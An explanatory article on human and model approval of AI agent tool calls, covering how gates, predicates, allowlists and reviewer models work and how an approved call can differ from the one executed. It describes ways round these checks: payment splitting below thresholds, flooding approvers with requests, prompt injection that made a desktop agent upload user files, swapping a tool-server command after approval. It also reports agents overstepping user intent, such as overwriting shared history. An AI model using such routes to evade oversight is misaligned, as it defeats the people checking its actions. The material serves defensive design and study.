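# Human approval of AI agent tool calls, and how it fails when the check and the executor see different inputs

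## What is an approval gate, and what happens to a tool call on its way through it?

An approval gate is a checkpoint in the software around an AI agent. It receives each action the agent requests and lets it run, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. Coding assistants use them before they run a command, and customer-service agents use them before they cancel an order or issue a refund. The gate protects only if the action that runs is the same one that the gate checked and the person saw.

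An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop. The model produces only text, so a developer describes tools it can request, such as a function that looks up an account. The model requests a tool with a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs its own code with the arguments, and sends back the result, and the model then gives its final answer or makes more calls.

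An approval gate fits between the second step and the third. This is possible because the model never touches the refund system or the file system directly. Other code, called the executor, carries out the call, and it can wait for approval. The term "executor" also covers any shell, file system or outside service that interprets the arguments again.

Each function tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description that lists each argument's name and type and whether the model must supply it. The schema and the arguments both use JSON, a common text format for structured data.

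Developers stop some calls before they take effect because an agent may make mistakes or be manipulated. According to AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, an agent may select the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong parameters. It can often correct itself by trying again, which is fine for a lookup but risky for a change to a database. An attacker may also plant instructions in the documents and web pages an agent reads. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* warns that the agent will comply with such instructions, and advises having a user confirm certain actions first.

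The gate predicate is the rule or function that reads a tool call and determines whether it needs approval. The gate needs one because reviewers who must approve every call soon approve them without scrutiny, a pattern that AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes as rubber-stamping.

### One refund, stage by stage

For example, a shop's support agent might have a tool named `refund` that takes three arguments. `order` is text, and the model must supply it. `amount` is an optional number, and if it is missing, the tool refunds the full price of the order. `currency` is optional text with a default of EUR, the value that software supplies when the argument is missing. The shop's gate predicate holds any refund above 25 for a person to review.

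A customer reports a damaged item on order A17, and the model responds with a refund of 40. Nobody is attacking the shop, and every component works as its developer intended.

1. Model output. The model generates the tool name `refund` and a string of characters, `{"order": "A17", "amount": 40}`. The application receives both. So far the arguments are only text.

2. Parsing. A JSON parser turns the string into an object in memory with two fields, the text "A17" and the number 40. The application now holds two versions of the call, because the original string usually stays in the conversation history.

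3. Schema validation. A validator compares the object with the schema. The order is text, the amount is a number, and there are no unknown fields, so the call passes. A validator that only checks leaves the object as it was.

4. Defaults and coercions. The framework adds the missing currency. It may also convert types, which programmers call coercion: if the tool's code declares the amount as a decimal, the integer 40 becomes 40.0. The framework now holds a third version, `{"order": "A17", "amount": 40.0, "currency": "EUR"}`, with a field that the model never wrote.

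5. Gate predicate. The rule reads the amount, finds it above 25, and returns the verdict that a person must decide. Depending on the framework, it reads the object from stage 2 or the completed one from stage 4. For this call the verdict is the same either way.

6. Text shown to a person. The application turns one of its versions into a line on a screen: refund 40.00 EUR on order A17? A member of staff reads the line and presses "approve". What she has in front of her is a rendering of the call, and the application chose which fields went into it.

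7. Stored pending call. The answer may take a minute or a weekend, so the application writes the call to a file, a database or the message history. Storage holds yet another version, usually as text again.

8. Resumption. A process, possibly on another machine, loads the stored text, parses it into a new object, and matches the approval to the pending call. Some frameworks repeat stages 3 to 5 here, using whatever tool definition and rule are in force by then.

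9. Executor. The `refund` function receives the arguments and builds a request for the payment service. That service counts in cents, so the function writes 4,000. It also looks up which card paid for A17.

10. Effect. The payment service returns 40 euros to the customer's card. It has seen only the request from stage 9. It has no access to the predicate's verdict or to the line on the screen.

A refund of 10 would skip stages 6 to 8 and go straight from the predicate to the executor. Many validation libraries also shorten the path by checking and converting in a single operation, which merges stages 3 and 4. Some tools have no schema. OpenAI's custom tools, for example, accept an arbitrary string from the model, such as Python code. Unless the developer adds a check, the executor is the first program to parse that string.

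Even the harmless call can arrive in more than one form. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's arguments follow the schema reliably, while in ordinary mode they follow it on a best-effort basis. Strict mode requires the schema to mark every field as required, so an optional field becomes one that may hold `null`, the JSON value for "nothing". The refund call would therefore contain a currency field set to `null` in strict mode, but could omit the field in ordinary mode. If the developer leaves the setting out, one OpenAI interface tries to convert the schema to strict form and falls back to non-strict if it cannot, while the other stays non-strict. The code for stage 4 has to handle both forms, and so does the predicate if it reads the call before stage 4.

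### Where frameworks place the gate

Few developers write all ten stages themselves. They take an agent framework, and the framework settles most of the order.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for Python and JavaScript, lets a developer mark a tool as always needing approval or attach a predicate to it. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for the Python edition, the predicate receives "parsed tool parameters", so it runs after stage 2. The guide does not specify whether the library has filled in the tool's defaults by then. Its sample predicate, which holds emails with the word "refund" in the subject line, treats a missing subject as an empty string but does not pass that value on to the tool. The JavaScript edition's own *Human-in-the-loop* guide says the library evaluates the predicate when a call "is about to execute".

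From there the two editions behave alike. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns the pending items and a resumable state to the application. The application approves or rejects each item and continues the same run from that state. The sample programs in both languages save the state to a file and load it again before they ask the person, so stage 7 precedes stage 6. The question they ask uses the arguments from the result still in memory, while the run continues from the copy loaded from the file. The two copies are identical in a demonstration, where they are moments apart, but a production system that keeps approvals waiting overnight has to ensure for itself that they still match.

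Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes the AI SDK for applications written in TypeScript. In AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, the gate comes later in the sequence, and its predicate receives typed input after the schema has been applied. The sample rule for a payment tool denies the call if the user is not an administrator, asks a person about amounts over 1,000, and lets the rest run. A schema can also transform the input, for example by removing a field. The approval request then carries both the transformed input for the person and the original for the record. When execution resumes, the library derives the transformed input again from the original and rejects the call if the result differs from what the person approved.

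A manual approval in the AI SDK takes two calls to the agent. The first ends with a request for approval, and the tool runs during the second. Between them, in the usual chat set-up, the server stores nothing. The pending call sits in the message history in the user's browser, which sends the whole history back with the next turn. Stage 7 thus takes place on a machine that the operator does not control. AI SDK treats that history as untrusted input for this reason, and checks the arguments against the schema and the policy a second time at stage 8. (Developers can add a signature that ties the approval to the call.)

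Amazon Bedrock Agents divides the work differently because Amazon runs the agent loop as a service, and the customer's application sits outside it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, AWS closed the product to new customers on July 30, 2026, and directs them to a successor, AgentCore. Existing agents continue to work, and the product's two approval patterns still show how much depends on who executes the call.

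In the first pattern, user confirmation, the gate doesn't check a call's arguments when deciding whether to stop it. AWS's reference page *FunctionDefinition* describes the setting as a switch on each function, either ENABLED or DISABLED, so a refund of 4 and a refund of 4,000 would both stop or both run. When a call stops, the service sends the function's details to the application, which shows them to the user and returns CONFIRM or DENY. The agent service then makes the call itself, so stage 6 happens only in the application and stage 9 only in the service.

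The second pattern is return of control. The service hands the whole call to the application as a list of entries, each with a name, a type and a value, plus an identifier for the pending request, as described in AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*. The application executes the call and reports the result under the same identifier. It can also let the user edit the values first. In AWS's example, an employee with a balance of 5 days asks for 3 days of leave. The agent checks the request against the balance, and the employee then changes the 3 to 100. The agent's check has already passed with the original value, so only a check in the leave system itself can refuse the request. AgentCore keeps this pattern but calls it inline function tools.

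In Bedrock, defaults can also enter a tool call before the application sees it. AWS warns in *Configure agent to request information from user to increase accuracy* that, unless an agent is told to ask the user for missing parameters, it will fill them with default values or values the model makes up. To the person reviewing the call, an invented value looks the same as one the user typed.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a framework for testing AI models, Inspect, that puts the gate for ordinary tool calls after validation and type conversion. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, the approver receives the converted arguments as JSON, including defaults from the tool's data models, and Inspect then rebuilds the tool's input from that JSON. In the refund example, the function's input at stage 9 would therefore come from the same text that was approved. However, when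 an agent runs its own tool loop and connects to Inspect through a bridge, the approver receives the arguments as the agent supplied them, without conversion.

Some model providers run certain tools on their own servers while the model is still generating its response, so the application learns of the call too late to approve it. AI SDK leaves such tools outside its approval system. UK AISI's Inspect is stricter about remote tool servers. If an approval policy is active, Inspect raises an error and does not send the server to the provider.

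In the refund run, the number 40 starts as two characters, becomes an integer and then a decimal, appears on a screen, is stored as characters, is read back as a decimal, and goes to the payment service as 4,000 cents. The copies agree because every conversion treats a plain whole number the same way. Conversions may treat a less simple value differently, and then the gate's decision can rest on a different input from the one the executor acts on. This is a gate-executor mismatch, and it can arise at any stage that rewrites the call or reads it afresh. Placing the gate later removes some of these risks but not all of them, because the call has to wait somewhere while a person decides, and the executor interprets the arguments again after even the latest check.

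## Which calls should stop for a person, and who or what decides?

The shop in the refund example asks a person to approve every refund above 25. It could ask about every refund instead, or let software review them all. Developers can choose which calls stop by using a fixed flag on a tool, a condition on the arguments, a list of permitted or forbidden items, a standing rule, or a second model that reviews each call. Most products combine several of these.

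### Fixed flags and rules on arguments

The simplest gate is a fixed flag. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, and every call to it stops. The gate reads only the tool's name and computes nothing that could crash or time out. Mistakes come from the developer, who may forget to flag a new tool or overlook what a flagged one can do. A shell tool can run any command under a single name, so flagging it stops even directory listings, while leaving it unflagged lets every deletion through.

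A predicate on arguments can distinguish a small refund from a large one, but only if the amount it compares with 25 is the amount the payment service will pay out. A predicate can also check file paths. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform where coding agents help run scientific workflows, agents may edit the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. The designers chose this rule after trying out the deployment, because an unprompted write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. The rule works only if the gate correctly resolves each path to the location where the write will happen.

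A predicate that checks one call at a time doesn't account for the total across calls. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated an agent that splits a large payment into pieces below the threshold. Splitting avoided approval every time when the gate checked each piece alone, and never when the gate also kept a running total. By default, their gateway requires a fresh approval after five effects or 200 dollars within ten minutes.

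A predicate may also fail outright, for instance because a field it needs is missing. The code around it should then fail closed, meaning it refuses the call or asks a person. If the person doesn't answer and there is no time limit, the agent hangs. OpenAI advises developers of security-testing agents to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe action, typically blocking the operation.

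### Lists and standing rules

An allowlist names the calls that may run without approval, and a blocklist names those that may not. If a call is one nobody anticipated, such as a call to a newly added tool, it waits for a person under an allowlist but runs at once under a blocklist. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the guide to an approval feature in a toolkit for building agents, describes both options. A developer can list the tools that skip approval, or let every tool skip it apart from named exceptions.

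The entries also have to be as harmless as their author believes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent. Cowork could contact only approved internet domains, including Anthropic's own, which it needs to work. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The gate checked the destination, which was on the list, but the service that received the request acted on the attacker's access key inside it. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that forwards requests to its service only if they carry the session's own token. With lists of shell commands, the program that checks a command and the shell that runs it can also parse the same text differently.

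A standing rule is an approval given in advance for a class of calls, often through a button such as "always allow". In Strands Agents, a developer can let people answer a prompt with "trust", which approves the current call and every later call to the same tool in that session, whatever the arguments. Someone who answers "trust" when the agent asks to delete old logs also approves deleting anything else that tool can reach.

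AWS advises against such wildcards and recommends tying each rule to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and making rules revocable. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built fixes every argument at its approved value, except for an amount, which has a cap, and some free text. Calls that don't match a rule go back to a person, so a rule that is too narrow does little harm, but one that is too wide lets calls through with no sign that anything went wrong.

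In practice, people write broad rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

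Users can also set standing rules by consequence instead of by tool. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a gate where the user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting something. A language model reads each tool's name, description and schema and assigns the tool to categories. The gate asks a person if the request fails, the model's answer is invalid or the model's confidence is low.

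Yan tested this part on 120 hand-labelled tools. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the gate failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced that only to 11%, because the model had high confidence in most of its mistakes. The model also didn't use a call's arguments, so its output reflected what a tool can do in general rather than what a particular call would do.

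### A model in the reviewer's place

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a reviewer model for their coding agents. It approves or denies the calls that would otherwise stop for a person. The feature is called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

In both products, the reviewer sees only some tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read and search tools and edits inside the project directory run without review, and the reviewer judges the rest. Rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as "any Python command", do not apply in auto mode, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

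Codex works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and servers a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer judges only requests that would otherwise stop for a person, mostly requests to go beyond those limits. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review.

The reviewer has to correctly judge what the call will do and whether the user authorised it. The companies disagree about what it should read. Anthropic gives its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and all tool results. The agent then can't argue for its calls, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. OpenAI includes tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning.

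AWS objects to letting a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent make the final decision on risk, because an attacker could manipulate it into classifying a request as harmless. It wants fixed rules to make that decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's design. By OpenAI's own figures, its reviewer denied 99.3% of actions in a set of artificial prompt-injection cases, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

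Anthropic's reviewer works in two passes. A quick yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower pass then reasons about the flagged calls, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4% on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. The second pass also clears some calls that it should have blocked. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17%, or about nine misses, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but took a vague remark as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, but those cases were synthetic, so the two results are hard to compare. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reviewer models do much worse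 when they read the agent's description of a call instead of the call itself.

Each product sets a limit on repeated denials by the reviewer. Claude Code asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if there is no user to ask. Codex aborts the current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Codex reports a reviewer timeout to the agent separately from a denial, with a note that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe.

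### How often people approve

The companies adopted reviewer models largely because of approval fatigue, which is when people pay less attention as they approve one request after another. Anthropic found in its usage data that people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received on internal traffic. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and this difference is more telling than a high approval rate alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of preference. If so, a history of approvals is a poor basis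 for a standing rule.

Anthropic also measured attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor and not told which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic published the result as a reason to make its own product the default.

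Some users stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for an informed decision, for example because it showed a script's name but not what the script would do.

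Sandboxing and automated review both sharply reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing removed 84% of permission prompts in the company's internal use. With sandboxing, a prompt appears only when an agent tries to cross the sandbox's boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports the same design in Codex.

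Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use to illustrate the effect of adding a reviewer. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer route by itself, so only three actions reached the user. OpenAI estimates that interruptions fell roughly 200-fold overall and notes that the ratio depends on the use and the sandbox. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. These are the companies' own measurements of interruptions, and they don't measure harm.

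### Do frequent prompts add protection?

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that approval prompts add little and can make matters worse, because tired users approve without understanding, write overly broad rules or turn the checks off. As evidence, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the prompts may not have caused the difference.

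Yan's experiment favours prompts. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group allowed or denied every action individually. Another decided only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, which included all seven. The rest set standing rules for four categories before they began.

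The group that decided on every action answered 18 prompts and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. The group with the automated reviewer answered 10 and blocked 53.9%. The group with standing rules answered 10.9 on average and blocked only about 40%. Its members had mostly chosen "ask" (114 of their 140 rules), so they still had to decide, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful with each one. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rule group after the random assignment, and that group saw prompts only where its own rules called for them.

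The review conditions shaped the results of both experiments. Yan's participants answered at most 18 plain-language prompts, and in the group that decided on every action, more than a third of the prompts should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous shell command among dozens of harmless ones. People seem able to review requests that are few and readable, at least when bad ones are not rare. Neither experiment is evidence that they can do so for hundreds of commands a day.

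Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who actually checks every action. Experienced Claude Code users may supervise differently. They use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

### Floods of requests

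An attacker who controls an agent can deliberately cause fatigue by sending requests until the person approves one. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the libraries and programs that run an agent's loop, and were able to measure this flooding in seven. None of the seven limited the number or rate of approval requests within a run. In five, a single model turn could raise 20 pending approvals.

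To limit approval requests, the researchers' defensive gateway allows one pending request per session, merges identical retries, and locks the agent out after three denials. Flooding the approver with requests still got a bad action approved in 45% to 60% of trials, compared with every trial when the limits were off. The approver was a program, not a person. It read the main fields of each request and overlooked suspicious differences at rates the researchers had assumed, so the figures don't measure how often people would approve a bad action.

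Limits on repeated requests help less than one might expect because each request still allowed gives the attacker another chance. If an approver misses one bad request in five and the lockout comes after three denials, the attacker has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one of three bad requests approved.

### The trade between prompts and the predicate

A gate that prompts people less often needs a better rule for deciding when to prompt. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with approvers who grow less careful with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gate never prompted, 35% when it always prompted, and 31% when it prompted only about amounts and new payees. In that last case, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the rule let through without a prompt, rather than from approvers' mistakes. The ranking of the three policies depends on how quickly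 approvers are assumed to tire.

The shop's refunds show the same tradeoff on a small scale, using invented numbers. The shop handles 1,000 refunds a week, and 10 of them are bad. Eight of the 300 refunds above 25 are bad, as are five of the 40 above 100. A reviewer who faces 300 prompts a week gets tired and catches 40% of the bad refunds she sees, but with 40 prompts she catches 90%.

| Threshold | Prompts a week | Bad refunds below the threshold | Bad refunds she approves | Bad refunds paid |
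|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 2 | 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 40 | 5 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 5.5 |

The higher threshold does better here and needs far fewer prompts, but this result depends on the reviewer's attention. If she could catch more than about 56% of the bad refunds at 300 prompts a week, the lower threshold would do better.

Suppose the predicate misreads the amount of one large bad refund and lets it run without a prompt. With the threshold at 25, the tired reviewer would have had a 40% chance of catching that refund, so the misreading adds 0.4 to the expected number of bad refunds paid. With the threshold at 100, the alert reviewer would have had a 90% chance, so it adds 0.9. A shop that stops every refund avoids this error because it doesn't need to check the amount, but its reviewer faces 1,000 prompts a week.

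## What must match for an approval to cover the action that runs?

The simplest answer is that the approved action must be the same as the action that runs. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) starts from this requirement in a study of coding agents, and payment law already contains a version of it. Kodathala and colleagues cite the European rules for remote payments, under which a payment's confirmation code works only for one amount and one payee. The payer must see both when confirming, and changing either invalidates the code.

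In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) calls for material equivalence between the approved operation and the one that runs. The two may differ in format, but not in anything that bears on permission. Requiring them to be identical byte for byte would have blocked the 40-euro refund, because the payment service received it as 4,000 cents, even though it was still the refund that the member of staff had approved. For Kumar, the operation includes the tool and its arguments, the target, the person and task it serves, and any surrounding conditions that could change its effect. The approval must also still be valid when the software uses it.

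All of this assumes that there is a specific approved call to compare with the one that runs. With a standing rule, there isn't.

### Approvals given before the call exists

Suppose a developer allows every command that begins with `npm run test`, which starts a project's automated tests. She has approved a pattern before the agent has written any of the commands that will match it. An earlier version of Wang's paper compared one approved action with one executed action, but Wang dropped that comparison because of rules like this one.

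The revised version separates the grant from the call. A grant, G, records who gave the permission, which agent and session received it, which tool it concerns, and its scope, such as a pattern of commands. A call, c, consists of the agent and session that issue it, the tool and the arguments. For the approval to cover the call, two things must be true. The call must be admissible under the grant, meaning that its fields fit what the grant covers. Its effects must also lie within what the grant permits:

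E(c, σ) ⊆ Perm(G, c)

Here σ is the state of the machine when the call runs, E(c, σ) is everything the call does in that state, including through other programs it starts, and Perm(G, c) is the set of effects the grant permits for that call. If either part of the condition fails and the software runs the call without asking again, the approval didn't cover the action. A one-off approval is a grant whose scope includes only one call.

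The condition includes σ because the same command can do different things on different machines. In Wang's main example, a developer approves the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves changes to a project's history. The project has a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, that adds every changed file to the commit. When the agent later issues the approved command, the commit includes an edit to a notes file that the developer had not meant to save. The call is admissible, but its effects go beyond what the grant permits.

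In Wang's test of Claude Code, this happened in 9 of 20 runs. In ten others, the agent tried a narrower command that named the file to commit. Claude Code refused it because it did not match the approved text, although the command it did allow committed too much.

A call can also fail the admissibility test. Wang gave a main agent permission to run one script and had it hand the job to a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts for part of a task. The subagent ran the script in 18 of 19 runs, although it had been granted no permissions, because Claude Code's rule matching does not check which agent makes a call. A gate could catch this by checking that the agent making the call is the one recorded in the grant. That kind of check would not catch the commit, where every recorded field matches.

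The weak point of this formulation is that somebody has to define what a grant permits. Wang listed the excluded effects for each test scenario based on the text of the rule, without asking developers what they thought they were approving. A developer who had installed the commit hook might say it worked as intended. Wang's treatment of sessions is harder to accept. Wang counts a saved "always allow" rule as exceeded whenever it takes effect in a later session, and so finds a failure in 20 of 20 runs. Many people who choose "always allow" presumably mean it to cover later sessions too. Wang acknowledges that this is a stipulation, and the 20 out of 20 result mostly reflects it. The paper is also a working draft, and its measurements cover one product with one model.

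Kodathala and colleagues define coverage more narrowly. An action may run only if the user approved that exact action or signed a grant whose constraints the action satisfies. Each grant also has an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. This definition is easier to check because their gateway works out the "effect" from the call itself, but for the same reason, the gateway would probably miss the extra file in Wang's commit.

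Kumar adds that a person may approve a whole task whose details can still change, but only if the prompt makes clear how broad the approval is and the approval still limits every later effect. A button labelled "trust", with no explanation of what it covers, would probably not meet these conditions.

### Grant, premise and binding

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, applies the test at one particular moment, when the effect becomes permanent. For a support ticket, that is when the ticket service writes the change to its database. An approval covers the change only if all of these hold at that moment:

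- Grant: somebody with the authority to do so has approved this exact effect, and the approval is still in force.
- Premise: the facts that the approval relied on are still true.
- Binding: the request that is about to run is the one that the approval covers.

The full scheme also requires that any earlier steps have finished and that nobody has cancelled the work the action belongs to.

In Santos-Grueiro's running example, an agent has approval to change the status of ticket 42. The grant is approval number 3. The premise is that the ticket is still at version 7, as it was when the owner gave the approval. The binding consists of the target, the operation and a digest of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do.

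Suppose the request that reaches the service is for ticket 99. The approval is still in force and neither ticket has changed, but the binding fails because the approval is for ticket 42. If the request is for ticket 42 but somebody has edited the ticket in the meantime, it is now at version 8 and the premise fails. If the owner withdraws the approval without editing the ticket, a check on the ticket's version would pass even though the agent no longer has permission to change anything.

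The binding is what the request states, and a premise is something the decision took for granted. A file path in the arguments is part of the binding, while the file's contents are a premise. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an accounting example in which somebody approves the payment of invoice 4711 and the vendor is then blocked. The payment request has not changed, but the old approval no longer authorises it because what Santos-Grueiro calls a premise has failed.

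A gate can check the binding by comparing the request with the approved one, which requires no knowledge of invoices. It can check the vendor's status only if someone has declared that status as a premise.

Making an approval depend on too many facts can block valid requests. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, three test services tied each approval to a counter that went up whenever anything in the service changed. They refused all six invalid requests, but also all nine valid ones. When the approvals depended only on facts relevant to the action's effect, the services still refused the six invalid requests and accepted all nine valid ones.

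A standing "always allow" rule can authorize calls under this scheme if the approval service uses it to create a separate approval for each exact call. The rule's recorded scope must cover the operation's full input, which for a shell command would include its arguments and the directory it runs in.

A single approval must also meet all the conditions. Suppose approval 3 was for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version, then withdraws it but not approval 3. A gate that checks each condition separately finds that approval 3 is in force and that approval 4's premise, that the ticket is at version 8, is true. It lets the change through, although the only approval for version 8 has been withdrawn.

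The rule requires a single approval that meets every condition, but the gate establishes only that each condition is met by some approval, which may be a different one each time. Santos-Grueiro confirmed with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that separate checks can admit such a change even when every record is genuine. This error appears only in cases constructed for the study, not in any of the published flaws that Santos-Grueiro reviewed.

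### Mismatches and mistaken approvals

A refund can be wrong for different reasons even though a staff member approved it. The screen may have shown 40 euros when the stored call already contained 400, so the approval never covered the call. The screen and the call may both have contained 40 euros, but somebody changed the stored amount to 400 while the call waited overnight. Or the screen may have shown 400 euros and the payment service paid 400, but the staff member should have refused the refund.

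All of these failures are gate-executor mismatches except the overlooked 400 in the last case, where the person wrongly approved the same call that the executor ran. Kumar excludes such cases from the definition of loopjacking, and Kodathala and colleagues put them outside their threat model, since a person can approve a harmful action that the screen shows accurately. Because the approved and executed calls already match, preventing this error takes better judgement from the reviewer or a rule that forbids the action whatever the reviewer decides.

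A change in what the approver relied on counts as a mismatch, even if the call stays the same. If a person approves a call to run a script and somebody then rewrites the script, the executor runs the new contents under an approval based on the old ones.

Finding a mismatch that existed before approval also takes a different test from finding one that arose afterward. Kumar points out that checking only for changes after approval will miss a command that the screen misrepresented all along, and checking only the screen will miss a change made after a correct review. Wang's commit hook was in place before the developer approved anything, so a check for later changes would have found nothing. Catching it would mean inspecting the project's hooks before approval, which Wang suggests but did not try.

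Kumar's term also applies only when an attacker can cause the mismatch and could not have achieved the same effect without the approval. A gate-executor mismatch can occur without such an attacker. Wang's scenarios involve an ordinary task and no malicious instructions, although Wang did plant the hook.

### Seventeen fixed flaws

Santos-Grueiro looked for such failures in security advisories, the public notices in which software makers describe flaws and their fixes. The seventeen advisories that qualified concern Claude Code, the code editor Cursor, and OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on several connected machines, called nodes.

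Santos-Grueiro set the inclusion rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory, or its entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, had to name a fixed version. It also had to describe a permission (an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy) and a lasting effect outside the scope of that permission. The rules exclude command-parsing errors, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran without any approval. Santos-Grueiro dropped four more advisories because their wording was open to dispute.

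In 12 of the 17, nothing had changed between approval and execution, and the product simply did something that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. Five of the 17 cases show the range:

| Product | Approved | Executed | Change after approval? | Condition broken | What the fix checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An entry for an outside tool server | The entry's command, edited later | Yes | Binding | Asks again when the entry changes |
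| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The same command with a rewritten script | Yes | Premise | The script matches a snapshot from the time of approval |
| OpenClaw | An action queued for a node | The same action after the operator had tightened the policy | Yes | Grant | The policy still allows the action when it leaves the queue |
| OpenClaw | A command in one directory | The same command in another directory | No | Binding | A reusable approval applies only to its own directory |
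| Claude Code | A plugin at one fixed version of its code | The latest code on a branch with the same name | No | Binding | The downloaded version matches the approved one |

The Cursor flaw involved servers that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A project's configuration lists each server's name and the command that starts it. Security researchers at Check Point explain that Cursor tied approval to the name alone. Someone with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command without asking again. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and 1.3 as fixed.

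In the OpenClaw script case, the approved argument values stayed the same but the contents of the script could differ, according to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026). A gate that compared the approved command with the executed one word for word would have found them equal.

In both the Cursor and OpenClaw cases, somebody swaps the contents after approval. Santos-Grueiro classes them differently because Cursor's command was part of the approved entry, while the script was outside the OpenClaw request. The distinction is slight, and Santos-Grueiro puts the Cursor failure under binding but its fix under the scope of the grant. An AI model that independently coded 12 of the advisories put the fix under binding too. This was the only fix it assigned to a different condition than Santos-Grueiro did, but it also differed on 3 of the 21 decisions about which advisories to include.

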